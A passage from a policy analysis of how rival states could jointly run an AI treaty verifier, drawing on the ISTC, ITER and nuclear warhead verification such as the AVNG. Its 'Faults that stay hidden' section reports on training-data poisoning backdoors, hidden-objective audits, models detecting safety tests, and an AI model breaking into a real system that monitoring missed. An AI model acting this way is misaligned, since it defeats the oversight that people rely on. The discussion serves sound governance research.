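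Both may be partly right. If an institute kept its scientists, they could go on designing weapons for Russia, but they would not be designing them for anyone else. In 1994 most Western governments thought it much more dangerous for the scientists to work for someone else. The choice was less obvious by 2007, when Russia could pay its scientists and fewer had a reason to leave.

### Why Russia left

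On 11 August 2010 President Dmitry Medvedev signed a decree withdrawing Russia from the ISTC and gave no explanation. Sergei Kislyak, the Russian ambassador in Washington, had negotiated the centre's creation. He later told The Moscow Times, "The mission has been accomplished."

He had a good case. The White House budget office had itself described the original goal as coping with an emergency, and by 2010 most Soviet-era weapons scientists had retired or died, according to WMD Junction. But Russia had other reasons. Its officials had long complained about the centre's tax-free status, and its security services worried about military and commercial spying. The government had come to find foreign aid embarrassing. The atomic energy ministry, which coordinated Russia's part in the ISTC, had become Rosatom, a state company that competed with the funders' own nuclear industries.

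The grants had also become much less valuable to Russia. In the 1990s, when the government struggled to pay its weapons scientists, it was reasonable to let foreign auditors into the institutes in exchange for hard currency. By 2011 Russia had almost $500 billion in currency reserves, roughly 3,000 times the value of its 355 unfinished ISTC projects, but it still had to admit the auditors. It had never gained any right to inspect the funders' laboratories, so it had none to lose by leaving.

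A more equal arrangement might have lasted longer, because Russia would have had something besides money to lose. But equality does not guarantee this, since the American government abandoned IIASA, where the two superpowers had equal standing. Russia's scientists wanted to keep the ISTC, but WMD Junction argues that they had lost their Soviet-era political influence, while security service veterans had gained influence.

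The founding agreement let any party leave on six months' notice, but leaving that quickly would have cut off hundreds of projects. In December 2010 the funders warned that the projects could finish normally only if Russia stayed until at least the end of 2014, according to the ISTC's *Statement of the 52nd Governing Board* (2010). Russia replied that projects awaiting signature would also need approval from Rosatom's export committee. In June 2011 it agreed to let all the funded projects finish before it gave notice. Russia gave up little by waiting, and its institutes kept receiving the money.

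The Moscow office closed after 15 July 2015, nearly five years after the decree, and the secretariat moved to Astana, in Kazakhstan. The centre's records of its work in Russia went to two Russian archives, according to the ISTC's *Withdrawal of the Russian Federation from the Agreement*. Canada, one of the funders, had given notice of its own withdrawal in May 2013 (ISTC, 2013).

### The two centres in 2026

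After Russia invaded Ukraine, the Russian defence ministry accused the Ukrainian centre of distributing grants for American biological weapons research. China repeated the accusation. Western governments rejected it, as did the centre, whose board "unanimously condemned" what it called a Russian disinformation campaign.

The centre kept working through the war. In September 2025 its board met in Moldova, with American representatives present, and approved $16.2 million for that year. Some of its work now has little to do with Soviet weapons scientists. It trains people in countries such as Moldova, Albania and North Macedonia to respond to chemical, biological and nuclear attacks, according to Science|Business' *US withdraws from multiple global research and technology organisations*.

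On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States, the Ukrainian centre's largest early funder, to withdraw from the centre and 65 other international organisations. His memorandum, published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), gives no specific reason for leaving the centre. Euromaidan Press reported that the European Union remained a funder. The centre's agreement did not stop a funder from leaving once it lost interest, just as the ISTC's had not stopped a recipient from leaving once it no longer needed the money.

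The ISTC was not on Trump's list. According to the ISTC, its board met in Armenia in October 2026, and the United States and Kazakhstan have opened a classroom in Almaty with a simulator for small nuclear reactors. Its executive director put its total funding since 1992 at about $1.5 billion, for more than 4,700 projects and 85,000 scientists (Angelieva, 2025, *Kazakhstan*). The ISTC now also works with partners in Africa, the Middle East and South Asia. Since Russia left, wealthy countries have mainly used it to support science and safety in friendly countries.

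## Where research facilities fail as models for an AI verifier

A fusion reactor or an X-ray laboratory produces results that all its members can use, while an AI verifier would judge its members. Some members might therefore want it to fail, and the others might find it hard to tell when it had failed.

### Members who want a wrong answer

ITER's suppliers made serious mistakes, but every member wanted the reactor vessel to fit together. A member that deliberately supplied a bad part would have damaged a machine it was paying for. Under an arms agreement, a state that plans to cheat gains if the verifier misses its violations, and a state that wants an excuse to leave gains if the verifier wrongly accuses its rival.

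Of the existing facilities, the science centres in Moscow and Kyiv came closest to this situation, because the funders audited institutes that might have had something to hide. But the institutes did not help build the auditors' tools, whereas each state in a joint verifier would help design the equipment used to check it.

Supporters of a joint verifier can reply that a state that intends to comply wants the verifier to be accurate, both to check its rival and to clear itself of false accusations. This is probably true of most states most of the time, but a state that intends to comply today might still plant a weakness in the verifier in case it wants to cheat later.

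### Verdicts that nobody else can repeat

If two states let only the verifier see their secret records, no outside laboratory can repeat its analysis. By contrast, a scientist who doubts a measurement from SESAME can take the sample to another synchrotron. At CERN, two separate experiments found the Higgs boson in 2012, which made the discovery much more convincing.

Assessments of AI companies already have this problem. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up research at the American company Anthropic. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives METR's main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another team with the same access might therefore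 have reached a different conclusion, and the public can't judge which team would be right.

Rival states would have other ways to check a verdict. They could watch data centres by satellite, track chip purchases, and test the verifier on invented records for which they knew the correct answers. These checks would protect against some errors better than others. A state knows whether it has kept the limit, so it will notice immediately if the verifier wrongly reports a violation. It doesn't know whether its rival has kept the limit, so it could miss the more dangerous error, in which the verifier wrongly clears the rival.

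### Faults that stay hidden

A superconducting magnet with a bad joint heats up when the current rises, and its operators can measure the heat. A trained AI model, by contrast, consists of billions of numbers that no engineer chose individually, and it can behave normally for years until a particular input triggers different behavior.

Planting such a behaviour may take little training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly and colleagues (2025) found that adding 250 documents to language models' training data was enough to make the models produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained a chosen phrase. The number needed was about the same for a model with 600 million parameters as for one with 13 billion, although the larger model was trained on far more text. A state that supplied a small part of a verifier's training data might therefore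 be able to tamper with it. But making a verifier overlook one country's violations could be harder than making it produce gibberish, which is a simple behaviour.

Investigators can sometimes find a goal that others have hidden in a model. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams that succeeded could examine the model's internal numbers and its training data, while the team that failed could only send the model questions and read its answers. This is encouraging for two states willing to open the verifier to each other completely. But the teams knew there was something to find, and the people who planted the goal were not a hostile government trying to defeat them.

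Behavioural tests have become less reliable as models have learned to recognise them. OpenAI says its newer models can often detect when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). When Britain's AI Security Institute tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 for behaviour its developers did not intend, the model considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in such a test, the institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). A model that recognises a test may not behave differently, but its good behaviour there is weaker evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

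The same doubt affects broader safety assessments. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argued that the company's models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what the developers intend. It acknowledged that the models might recognise tests more often than Anthropic believed. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, working only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training.

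Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Even behaviour that leaves a written record can go unnoticed. In January 2026 an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a real computer system during a cybersecurity test. Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation, but a mistake in the set-up had connected it to the internet. In July a search of about 141,000 transcripts found three similar incidents but missed this one because it left out some transcripts. Anthropic found it in August while collecting transcripts for METR, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The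 company then searched 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant. It found no further incidents as serious as these four. Searches this large are possible, but Anthropic ran this one only after finding the missed incident by chance.

A verifier could be much simpler than a company's AI models, which would make it easier to inspect. Its two owners could also examine it more thoroughly than any outside evaluator has examined a company's product. But because the owners are rivals, their main fear would be deliberate tampering, which is less of a threat inside a company. Anthropic, for example, rated the risk of somebody deliberately engineering misalignment into its models as low.

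### A decade's delay

ITER could survive its long delays because fusion will be just as useful when the reactor starts. A shared AI verifier has less room for delay because AI changes much faster. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6. By August, Anthropic's main risk assessment was about Mythos 5 and another model. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

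An old verifier could still be useful. If an agreement caps training runs at 10²⁷ operations, software that can add up the work of a data centre's chips will still be able to do so in ten years. The cap would go out of date sooner. If better methods halved the arithmetic needed for a given result every year, then after ten years a developer could achieve within the cap what would have taken about 10³⁰ operations at the start. Cheats would also find new ways to disguise training runs, and the states would have to agree on each update to the verifier, which could take longer than the cheats needed to adapt.

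### Measuring a warhead without seeing it

The closest precedent for an AI verifier comes from nuclear arms control. In 1996 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, began the Trilateral Initiative. Its aim was to let inspectors confirm that plutonium and uranium from dismantled weapons never went back into weapons.

In *The Trilateral Initiative*, Shea, who ran the IAEA's office for the project, explains that the agency's usual methods did not suit checking material from nuclear weapons. They were designed for civilian nuclear material, and detailed measurements of a weapon part could reveal how to make one. His *Report on the Trilateral Initiative* (2001) notes that the material could first be processed until it no longer revealed any secrets. But inspectors would then see it only after processing and could not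 be sure that it had come from a weapon.

Scientists from the three sides therefore worked on an information barrier. *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001), written by researchers from American laboratories, the IAEA and two Russian institutes, describes the approach. Detectors measure the radiation from a closed container, and a computer inside a shielded enclosure uses the measurements to check for a few agreed properties, called attributes.

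Such a system has to satisfy both the host and the inspectors. The host, whose secrets are in the container, must be sure that the equipment leaks none of them. Specialists call the process of establishing this "certification". The inspectors must be sure that the equipment shows a true result for the object in front of them, which is established through "authentication".

Checking the equipment conflicts with keeping its measurements secret. Inspectors would like to plug in a laptop and read the computer's memory, but the memory may contain those measurements. Whichever side builds the equipment, the other has reason to distrust it. Designing it together reduces the problem, but one side still has to look after it between inspections.

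Protecting secrets usually comes first in verification. In *AVNG System Objectives and Concept*, Razinkov, Kondratov and colleagues gave priority to protecting classified information and asked for "sufficient confidence" in the result. The UK government set a similar standard for its own research. Both host and inspectors had to approve any equipment as meeting an agreed specification and being unable to acquire sensitive information.

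### The AVNG

Russia's nuclear weapons laboratory at Sarov built the most complete example, a plutonium measuring system called the AVNG, with support from the American weapons laboratories at Los Alamos and Livermore. The Trilateral Initiative had set its requirements by July 2001, and the system was nearly finished when Budnikov and colleagues (2005) wrote *Progress of the AVNG System*. The Russians demonstrated it to American observers in June 2009.

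The AVNG checked a container for three things: whether it held plutonium, whether it held more than two kilograms of it, and whether the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 was below 0.1. Plutonium made for weapons contains little plutonium-240, so a low ratio suggests weapons material. For each check, the device showed a green light for yes or a red light for no. Three green lights would not prove that the container held part of a warhead, since any large enough lump of plutonium with a low ratio would produce them too.

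To help with authentication, the designers gave the AVNG an open mode for objects that were not secret. A monitor then showed the full measurements, so observers could compare them with the known contents. In secure mode, observers saw only the lights.

Seeing the AVNG work in open mode would give little assurance if it then behaved differently in secure mode. Thron, MacArthur and colleagues describe the designers' solution in *AVNG Authentication Features*. One computer controlled the system and kept track of which mode it was in, while another made the measurements. Data could pass from the measuring computer to the controlling one but not back, so the measuring computer received no information about whether the object was secret and did the same calculations every time.

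It would be much harder to prevent an AI verifier from detecting that it is being tested. The AVNG's measuring computer received only radiation data, while an AI verifier would read detailed records from data centres. Invented records might differ from real ones in many small ways, and a model could use any of these differences to recognise a test. Even the AVNG was somewhat vulnerable, because a dishonest programmer who knew the exact composition of the test objects could have written software to recognise them.

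### Three days in Sarov

The AVNG was in a secure area, so the American observers followed the demonstration by telephone from a conference room elsewhere on the site. Every afternoon they watched a video of the morning's work, with Russian experts there to answer questions. *AVNG System Demonstration*, by Kondratov, Livke and colleagues, reports that the lights were correct for every object.

| Object | Plutonium present | More than 2 kg | Ratio below 0.1 |
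|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 kg of plutonium, ratio 0.07 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 1 kg of plutonium, ratio 0.07 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 1 kg of plutonium, ratio 0.25 | Yes | No | No |
| Imitation made of other radioactive materials | No | Does not apply | Does not apply |

The observers had to make sure the video was genuine and recent. Each morning they gave the Russians an object nobody could have predicted, such as an airline baggage tag, and looked for it in that day's video. They telephoned at times they chose to ask the operators to smile and wave at the camera. They also chose which plutonium the operators would measure next, and once asked for a calibration with an empty container, which failed, as it should have.

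On the last day the Russians tested the secure mode. They filled in a groove that marked one container as not secret, removed the monitor and measured the container again. They also opened a door while the system was in secure mode and cut its power during a measurement, and it shut down as designed. *The Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration* describes a system with similar protection that American scientists had built and shown to a Russian delegation. The delegation chose a sample for the Americans to measure again, and afterwards examined the equipment up close.

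The Sarov demonstration left out the hardest cases. The Russians had made a fourth plutonium source at the limits for both mass and ratio (two kilograms and 0.10), but it does not appear among the measurements that Kondratov and colleagues describe. The object measured in secure mode only simulated a secret one, so the observers never had to trust the lights without knowing the contents.

The observers also relied on Russia for the test objects. One Russian site made the plutonium, and another measured it and sealed it in containers. American specialists confirmed that the measurement data matched the certificates, and the observers saw on video that the seals were intact. Thron and colleagues concluded that authentication generally cannot provide absolute confidence, so designers have to combine many partial safeguards.

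### Choosing a unit at random

One of these safeguards is for the host to build several identical units, say ten. The inspectors pick one at random to measure the secret object and take the other nine away to dismantle. They can't dismantle the tenth, because after the measurement it may contain secrets.

If the host has altered one unit, there is a 10 percent chance that the inspectors will use it without detecting the alteration, and a 90 percent chance that it will be among the nine they dismantle. If the host has altered two or more, the inspectors will always dismantle at least one of them. The host must therefore either leave all the units alone or risk at least a 90 percent chance of exposure, provided the inspectors can recognise an alteration.

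The inspectors would have had a reasonable chance of this with the AVNG. Its custom electronics were built from standard modules, each with one clear function, and its software from simple routines. Thron and colleagues suggested that this design would make it easier to select components at random, though the Sarov demonstration did not include random selection.

Selecting units at random would also protect an AI verifier's chips and circuit boards, because a supplier might alter some and not others. It would do little against a behaviour hidden in the trained model, because every unit would run the same model, and an inspection method that missed the behaviour in one unit would miss it in all of them.

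### Britain and Norway

Britain and Norway began a joint project with the non-governmental organisation VERTIC in 2007, according to their paper *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010). The project dealt with a problem that would have arisen if the IAEA had sent inspectors from many countries. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty bars states with nuclear weapons from helping states without them to build any, so inspectors from states without them must not learn a warhead's design.

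The UK and Norway swapped roles for their main exercise. Norway, which has no nuclear weapons, played a nuclear power dismantling a weapon, and British specialists played inspectors from a country without any. This let each see the other's difficulties without risking real secrets. In June 2009, the same month as the Sarov demonstration, they tested two prototypes of a jointly designed information barrier, according to the UK-Norway Initiative (2010). The facility and the weapon were mock-ups.

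The two countries then kept developing the barrier until at least 2015. They also studied what makes people trust an inspection, through six exercises for students from countries including Russia, the United States and Egypt, according to the UK-Norway Initiative (2015).

People can lose that trust easily. In a similar US-British exercise in 2010 and 2011, the inspectors were surprised that the hosts wanted them to justify some of their authentication checks. The two teams had expected different things, and friction soon developed, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*. The two countries were close allies with no real dispute between them. Rivals might read the same misunderstanding as an attempt to cheat or spy.

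### Why no treaty used them

The Trilateral Initiative ended in 2002, although it had seemed to be going well. In 2000 a conference of the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty called for its completion. The American energy secretary, the Russian atomic energy minister and the head of the IAEA reviewed its progress in Vienna on 18 September 2001, according to the IAEA (2001). But new leaders had taken office in Washington and Moscow, and Shea recalls that they decided to "call it a success, and walk away".

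By the time the AVNG worked, there was therefore no agreement it could be used to verify. The main treaties between the United States and Russia have limited missiles, bombers and launchers, which inspectors can count without measuring the plutonium inside a warhead. The British and Norwegian project was research from the beginning, and no treaty depended on its results.

These projects stopped for political reasons, but that does not mean the technology was ready. The AVNG was never used to convince a government that a rival's secret object was what the rival said it was. If it had been, American officials might not have trusted a Russian machine in a Russian laboratory, whatever its lights showed.

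Long development times made things worse. Governments have little reason to pay for verification equipment when no treaty is in sight, but once they want a treaty, they may lose interest before engineers can build the equipment. The AVNG took about eight years to go from requirements to a demonstration, though it only had to perform three yes-or-no checks on a metal whose properties do not change from year to year.

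The Trilateral Initiative produced a model legal agreement between the IAEA and a state with nuclear weapons. Shea and Rockwood think it could still serve as the basis for a future agreement.

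## Which arrangements could be used for an AI verifier

Most proposals for international AI institutions take either CERN or the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as their model. More recently, researchers have designed equipment that rival states could build together to check compliance with an agreement. An AI verifier could use parts of all these proposals and some rules from the older facilities.

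### A "CERN for AI"

People use the phrase "CERN for AI" for different things. The Simon Institute, a think tank in Geneva, counted 14 prominent proposals and three existing projects that have used the label. These include plans for a public laboratory to compete with AI companies, more computing power for Europe, an institute to test models for safety, and a single international project to build the most advanced models.

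In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, argues for a single project in which countries and companies pool their resources. They would first secure the chips and data centres, then work on safety, and only then build much more powerful models. A project far ahead of everyone else could slow down when it found a safety problem, which is harder for companies in close competition. Brundage admits that nobody has yet worked out the idea in enough detail for governments to adopt it.

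Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues (2025) offer a more detailed plan for Europe in *Building CERN for AI*. They estimate the plan would cost €30–35 billion over the first three years. The founding members would be European states and trusted partners such as Canada, which makes the plan easier to agree on but leaves out the United States and China.

Chatham House, a British think tank, considered a safety research institute. Such an institute might gain access to the best models from several companies, which no single laboratory could do. But researchers may need to copy a model to test it, and companies would be reluctant to allow that. The institute would also be hard to found because most of the leading companies are in the United States and China, which are rivals.

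None of these institutions would do a verifier's job. Members of a shared laboratory can see what happens inside it, but not what other members are doing in their own data centres. The Future of Life Institute (2024), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, therefore proposed both a shared facility for training the most advanced models and a separate inspectorate.

### An inspectorate like the IAEA

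The IAEA keeps accounts of nuclear material, sends inspectors to check them, and uses cameras, environmental samples and satellite images. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have called for something similar for AI. The great advantage of this arrangement is that it could start soon. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates data centre inspections as possible with today's technology, though they take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring.

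The main objection is that inspectors of AI have much less to measure. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) gives the example of the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25. The two missiles looked the same from outside, so inspectors told them apart by the neutrons their warheads gave off. There is no equivalent test for AI. Inspectors can count the chips in a data centre, but they cannot tell from the count whether the chips are being used to train a model or to run one for customers.

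The Future of Life Institute proposes letting countries import large numbers of AI chips only if they accept checks, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) also treats access to chips as the main incentive to join. This could work well for most countries, but it would put little pressure on the United States, whose companies design the best chips, and less and less on China as its own chips improve.

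*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit. The United States and China would form a council that decides by consensus, and either country could veto the decisions of a technical body under the council. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors.

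If either inspector refuses, the training does not start. This default suits the draft's purpose of halting progress towards superintelligence. Under an agreement that allowed most training, the same default would let each country block the other's legal training during an unrelated dispute. The draft's emergency rule is more widely useful. It lets the head of the technical body change certain limits immediately when waiting would be dangerous, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it.

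### Equipment that both sides build

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) proposes a neutral data centre that the parties would build, maintain and secure together. Each state's own data centres would first produce a short code from every batch of records. The state would later send the records to the neutral centre, where a computer would check first that they matched the code and then that they complied with the agreement. Changing the records would change the code, so a state could not substitute false records after producing the code. Neither side could read the other's records inside the centre.

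Harack and colleagues think this could work within a few years if governments made a serious effort. They prefer separate monitoring devices, such as ones attached to cables, over new features inside the AI chips, because new chips take years to replace old ones and chipmakers guard their designs. A separate device can be simple enough to make in an older chip factory, where both sides could watch it being made, and might be ready after several months of concentrated work.

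*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests making such devices more trustworthy by having all parties use the same simple, public design and take apart a random sample. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that does not require both sides to trust the same processor. Each side relies on its own parts and can observe what the other's parts send.

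Most of this equipment has not been built, and it would have to withstand governments trying to defeat it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that a state might spend billions of dollars on doing so. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) reviews ways to confirm that nobody has tampered with a chip during design or manufacture. It concludes that no single technique gives enough protection and recommends combining several.

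Governments could begin testing the equipment before they have a treaty. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) suggests giving the job to an American national laboratory, which might then work with similar projects abroad. Starting early would help avoid a repeat of what happened with the warhead equipment, which was ready only after governments had lost interest.

### A design for two rivals and four neutral states

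Suppose the United States and China agree to cap training runs at 10²⁷ operations and set up a verifier with four neutral states. The verifier reports whether each rival has kept to the limit but cannot switch off their chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) also describes agreements in which devices on the chips enforce the rules. Neither rival is likely to accept that, because a hidden flaw in such a device could let the other shut down its data centres.

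Each rival has three of the council's ten votes, and each neutral state has one. The table shows how much difference a one-vote change in the threshold makes. The last two columns use the same index of voting power as the ITER calculation.

| Votes needed | Smallest groups that can pass a measure | Power of each rival | Power of each neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Both rivals and one neutral, or one rival and all four neutrals | 33% | 8% |
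| 8 | Both rivals and two neutrals | 40% | 5% |

With a threshold of seven votes, either the United States or China could outvote the other with the support of all four neutral states, and neither rival would want to take that risk. With a threshold of eight, each rival has a veto, because the other five members have only seven votes. The two rivals together still need the votes of two neutral states, so they cannot weaken the verifier by a private deal. Eight is therefore the better threshold for software updates, the budget and the appointment of the head.

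If the council cannot agree, the current software keeps running and last year's budget continues. If the head's term ends without a successor, a deputy from a neutral state takes over, whereas ITER's rules would leave the post vacant. The head may install an urgent security fix for thirty days, as in the draft by Scher and colleagues, but only if an engineer from each rival state has examined and signed it.

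The council never votes on the results, because if it did, a state that had broken the limit could use its veto to suppress the finding. All six governments receive the results every month, and a notice whenever a state stops sending records.

ITER's way of dividing the work needs the biggest change. The neutral states can contribute the building, power and cooling in kind, since a fault in these would be inconvenient but would not change a verdict. The critical components are the monitoring devices and the verifier's computers, and neither rival can supply these ready-made. A factory in a neutral state makes them to a common public design while engineers from both rivals watch, and each rival takes apart a random sample.

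Random sampling does not help with the AI model, because every copy is the same. Each rival would therefore train its own model and let the other's inspectors examine the model and its training data. Both models would process both countries' records.

Using two models, one American and one Chinese, would give each government a model it can trust. But if each model missed 5 percent of violations, the United States would still put the risk of missing a Chinese violation at 5 percent, because it would expect the Chinese model to overlook it. The risk would fall to 0.25 percent only if the two models missed violations independently. The verifier should report the two results separately. If it called every disagreement "inconclusive", a cheating state could rig its own model to make any violation inconclusive.

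Staff from the neutral states work directly for the verifier, as most of ITER's staff do for ITER. The American and Chinese engineers are on secondment and openly answer to their governments, like the crews of the space station. Their working arrangement is adapted from Baker and colleagues. In the room with the American model, Americans operate the computers while Chinese guards control the doors and cables, so that Chinese records cannot leave. In the room with the Chinese model, the roles are reversed.

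Keeping one post occupied around the clock takes about five people working 35 hours a week. Each of the two rooms needs an operator and a guard, so each rival must send about ten people, plus cover for holidays.

If the guards work, very little information can leak. Each model gives one of three results for each country every month. Over ten years, one model's results for one country could carry at most about 190 bits, roughly as much as 24 characters of text.

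The verifier is in one of the neutral states, under a host-state agreement like CERN's with Switzerland. A second neutral state keeps a complete copy ready. Harack and colleagues point out that a state leaving an agreement might seize any hardware on its territory, which is a good reason to keep the verifier out of both rivals' countries. But the monitoring devices have to be in the rivals' own data centres, where each government could seize or disconnect them.

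### Chip controls and the fear of copying

American export controls would limit what the two countries could build together. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and it would probably not license the newest chips for a facility with Chinese operators. Even if it did, China could reasonably distrust American chips.

The verifier may be able to run on a small stock of older chips. Suppose ordinary software condenses the logs to 10 billion words and word fragments a day, and a model with 10 billion parameters reads them. Each word or fragment takes about two operations per parameter, so a day's reading takes 2 × 10²⁰ operations. An older chip that can do 10¹⁴ operations a second, working at 40 percent of that rate, does about 3.5 × 10¹⁸ operations a day. Fewer than 60 of these chips could do the reading, and the rivals could buy several times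 that number at the start as spares.

Joint research on the rivals' own chips would be much harder. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that designing verification hardware could require deep knowledge of existing chips, which governments may not want to share. It also notes that some proposals don't require this knowledge. The design here uses only devices that work without it, by measuring electricity and network traffic from outside.

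Both governments would also worry about theft of their AI models, since a model is a set of files that a thief could copy unnoticed. Under the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted, the technical body could ask for copies of a model during training and of the finished version. To check a cap on operations, the verifier doesn't need these copies. It receives only records of the chips' activity, and the models stay where they are.

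This restraint makes it easier for a state to cheat, for example by passing off training as work for customers. Baker and colleagues suggest rerunning random segments of a training run to check that a state has described it truthfully. That would be a much stronger test than reading logs, but the verifier would need the state's model, data and code, and preferably the same kind of chip. The two governments might allow such reruns later, inside the owner's data centre, if the first years went well.

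Each government should issue one export licence for the whole project when it signs the agreement. Without one, engineers might need separate permission for every conversation, as many of NASA's did. A later government could still withdraw the licence.

| Part of the design | Choice | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | Weighted vote, with a veto for each rival | Adapted from ITER |
| Deadlock | Last year's budget and software continue | Adapted from ITER's draft budget rule |
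| Results | Sent to all members without a vote | Untried among rivals |
| Building, power, cooling | Contributions in kind from neutral states | Borrowed from ITER |
| Monitoring devices and computers | Common design, joint inspection, random samples | Untried |
| AI model | One from each rival, open to the other | Untried |
| Neutral staff | Employed directly | Borrowed from ITER |
| Rivals' staff | Secondment, with each side guarding the other's room | Adapted from the space station |
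| Technology in the rivals' data centres | Withheld, apart from what the devices measure | Adapted from the space station |
| Main site | Neutral host with immunities | Borrowed from CERN and IIASA |
| Second site | Complete copy in another neutral state | Untried |

The arrangements the design borrows are mostly for the building and its staff. Nearly all the choices a president would have to find convincing, such as the devices and the models, are untried.

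### A sanctions crisis in the third year

Suppose two navies clash in the verifier's third year. The United States imposes sanctions on Chinese banks and technology companies. China expels American officials and refuses new visas. Both governments still officially support the cap on training.

A reserve fund would make missed payments manageable. If the verifier cost $200 million a year and members paid in proportion to their votes, the United States and China would each owe $60 million. If banks refused to handle China's payment, a reserve of one year's budget would cover the gap for more than three years, or for 20 months if the United States also stopped paying. China should keep its votes in the meantime, under a rule like SESAME's for members that are prevented from paying.

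The council stops making decisions because each rival vetoes whatever the other wants. The verifier keeps running on its old software, which is tolerable for a year or so. If someone finds a way to cheat the verifier, the thirty-day fix is unlikely to help, because an engineer from each side must sign it.

Either country could stop both models by calling its engineers home, even if the neutral host still admitted them. If the United States did this, the American model would have no operators, and the room with the Chinese model would have no American guards to protect American records. To avoid this, the neutral staff must train from the beginning as both operators and guards, and the rivals must agree in advance to accept them as substitutes.

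Inspections of the monitoring devices stop early, because Americans can no longer enter China to take devices apart and check for alterations. Suppose China has 1,000 devices and has altered 50 of them. If inspectors could recognise the alteration and took apart 20 devices at random each month, they would have about a 64 percent chance of finding an altered one in the first month and more than a 99 percent chance within six months.

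Inspectors from the neutral states could take over if China let them in. Otherwise, the parties could use video. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes live video inspections to confirm where exported chips are. It warns that serial numbers might be forged, and notes that adding physical sensors would make an inspection harder to fake. Video would show whether a device was still in place and its seals intact, but it is a poor substitute for taking the device apart.

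The verifier can therefore go on producing results through a sanctions crisis, although both sides would trust them less as the months passed. But it cannot force a government to keep sending records. If China stopped, every member would receive a notice, but the United States could not tell from it whether China was hiding a violation or retaliating for the sanctions.

The codes that Harack and colleagues propose would help here. China could withhold its records during the crisis while its data centres kept sending the codes, which reveal nothing about what the records contain. When relations improved, it could hand over the records, and the verifier could confirm that nobody had changed them in the meantime. If China cut off the codes as well, the United States would have to rely on satellites and spies.
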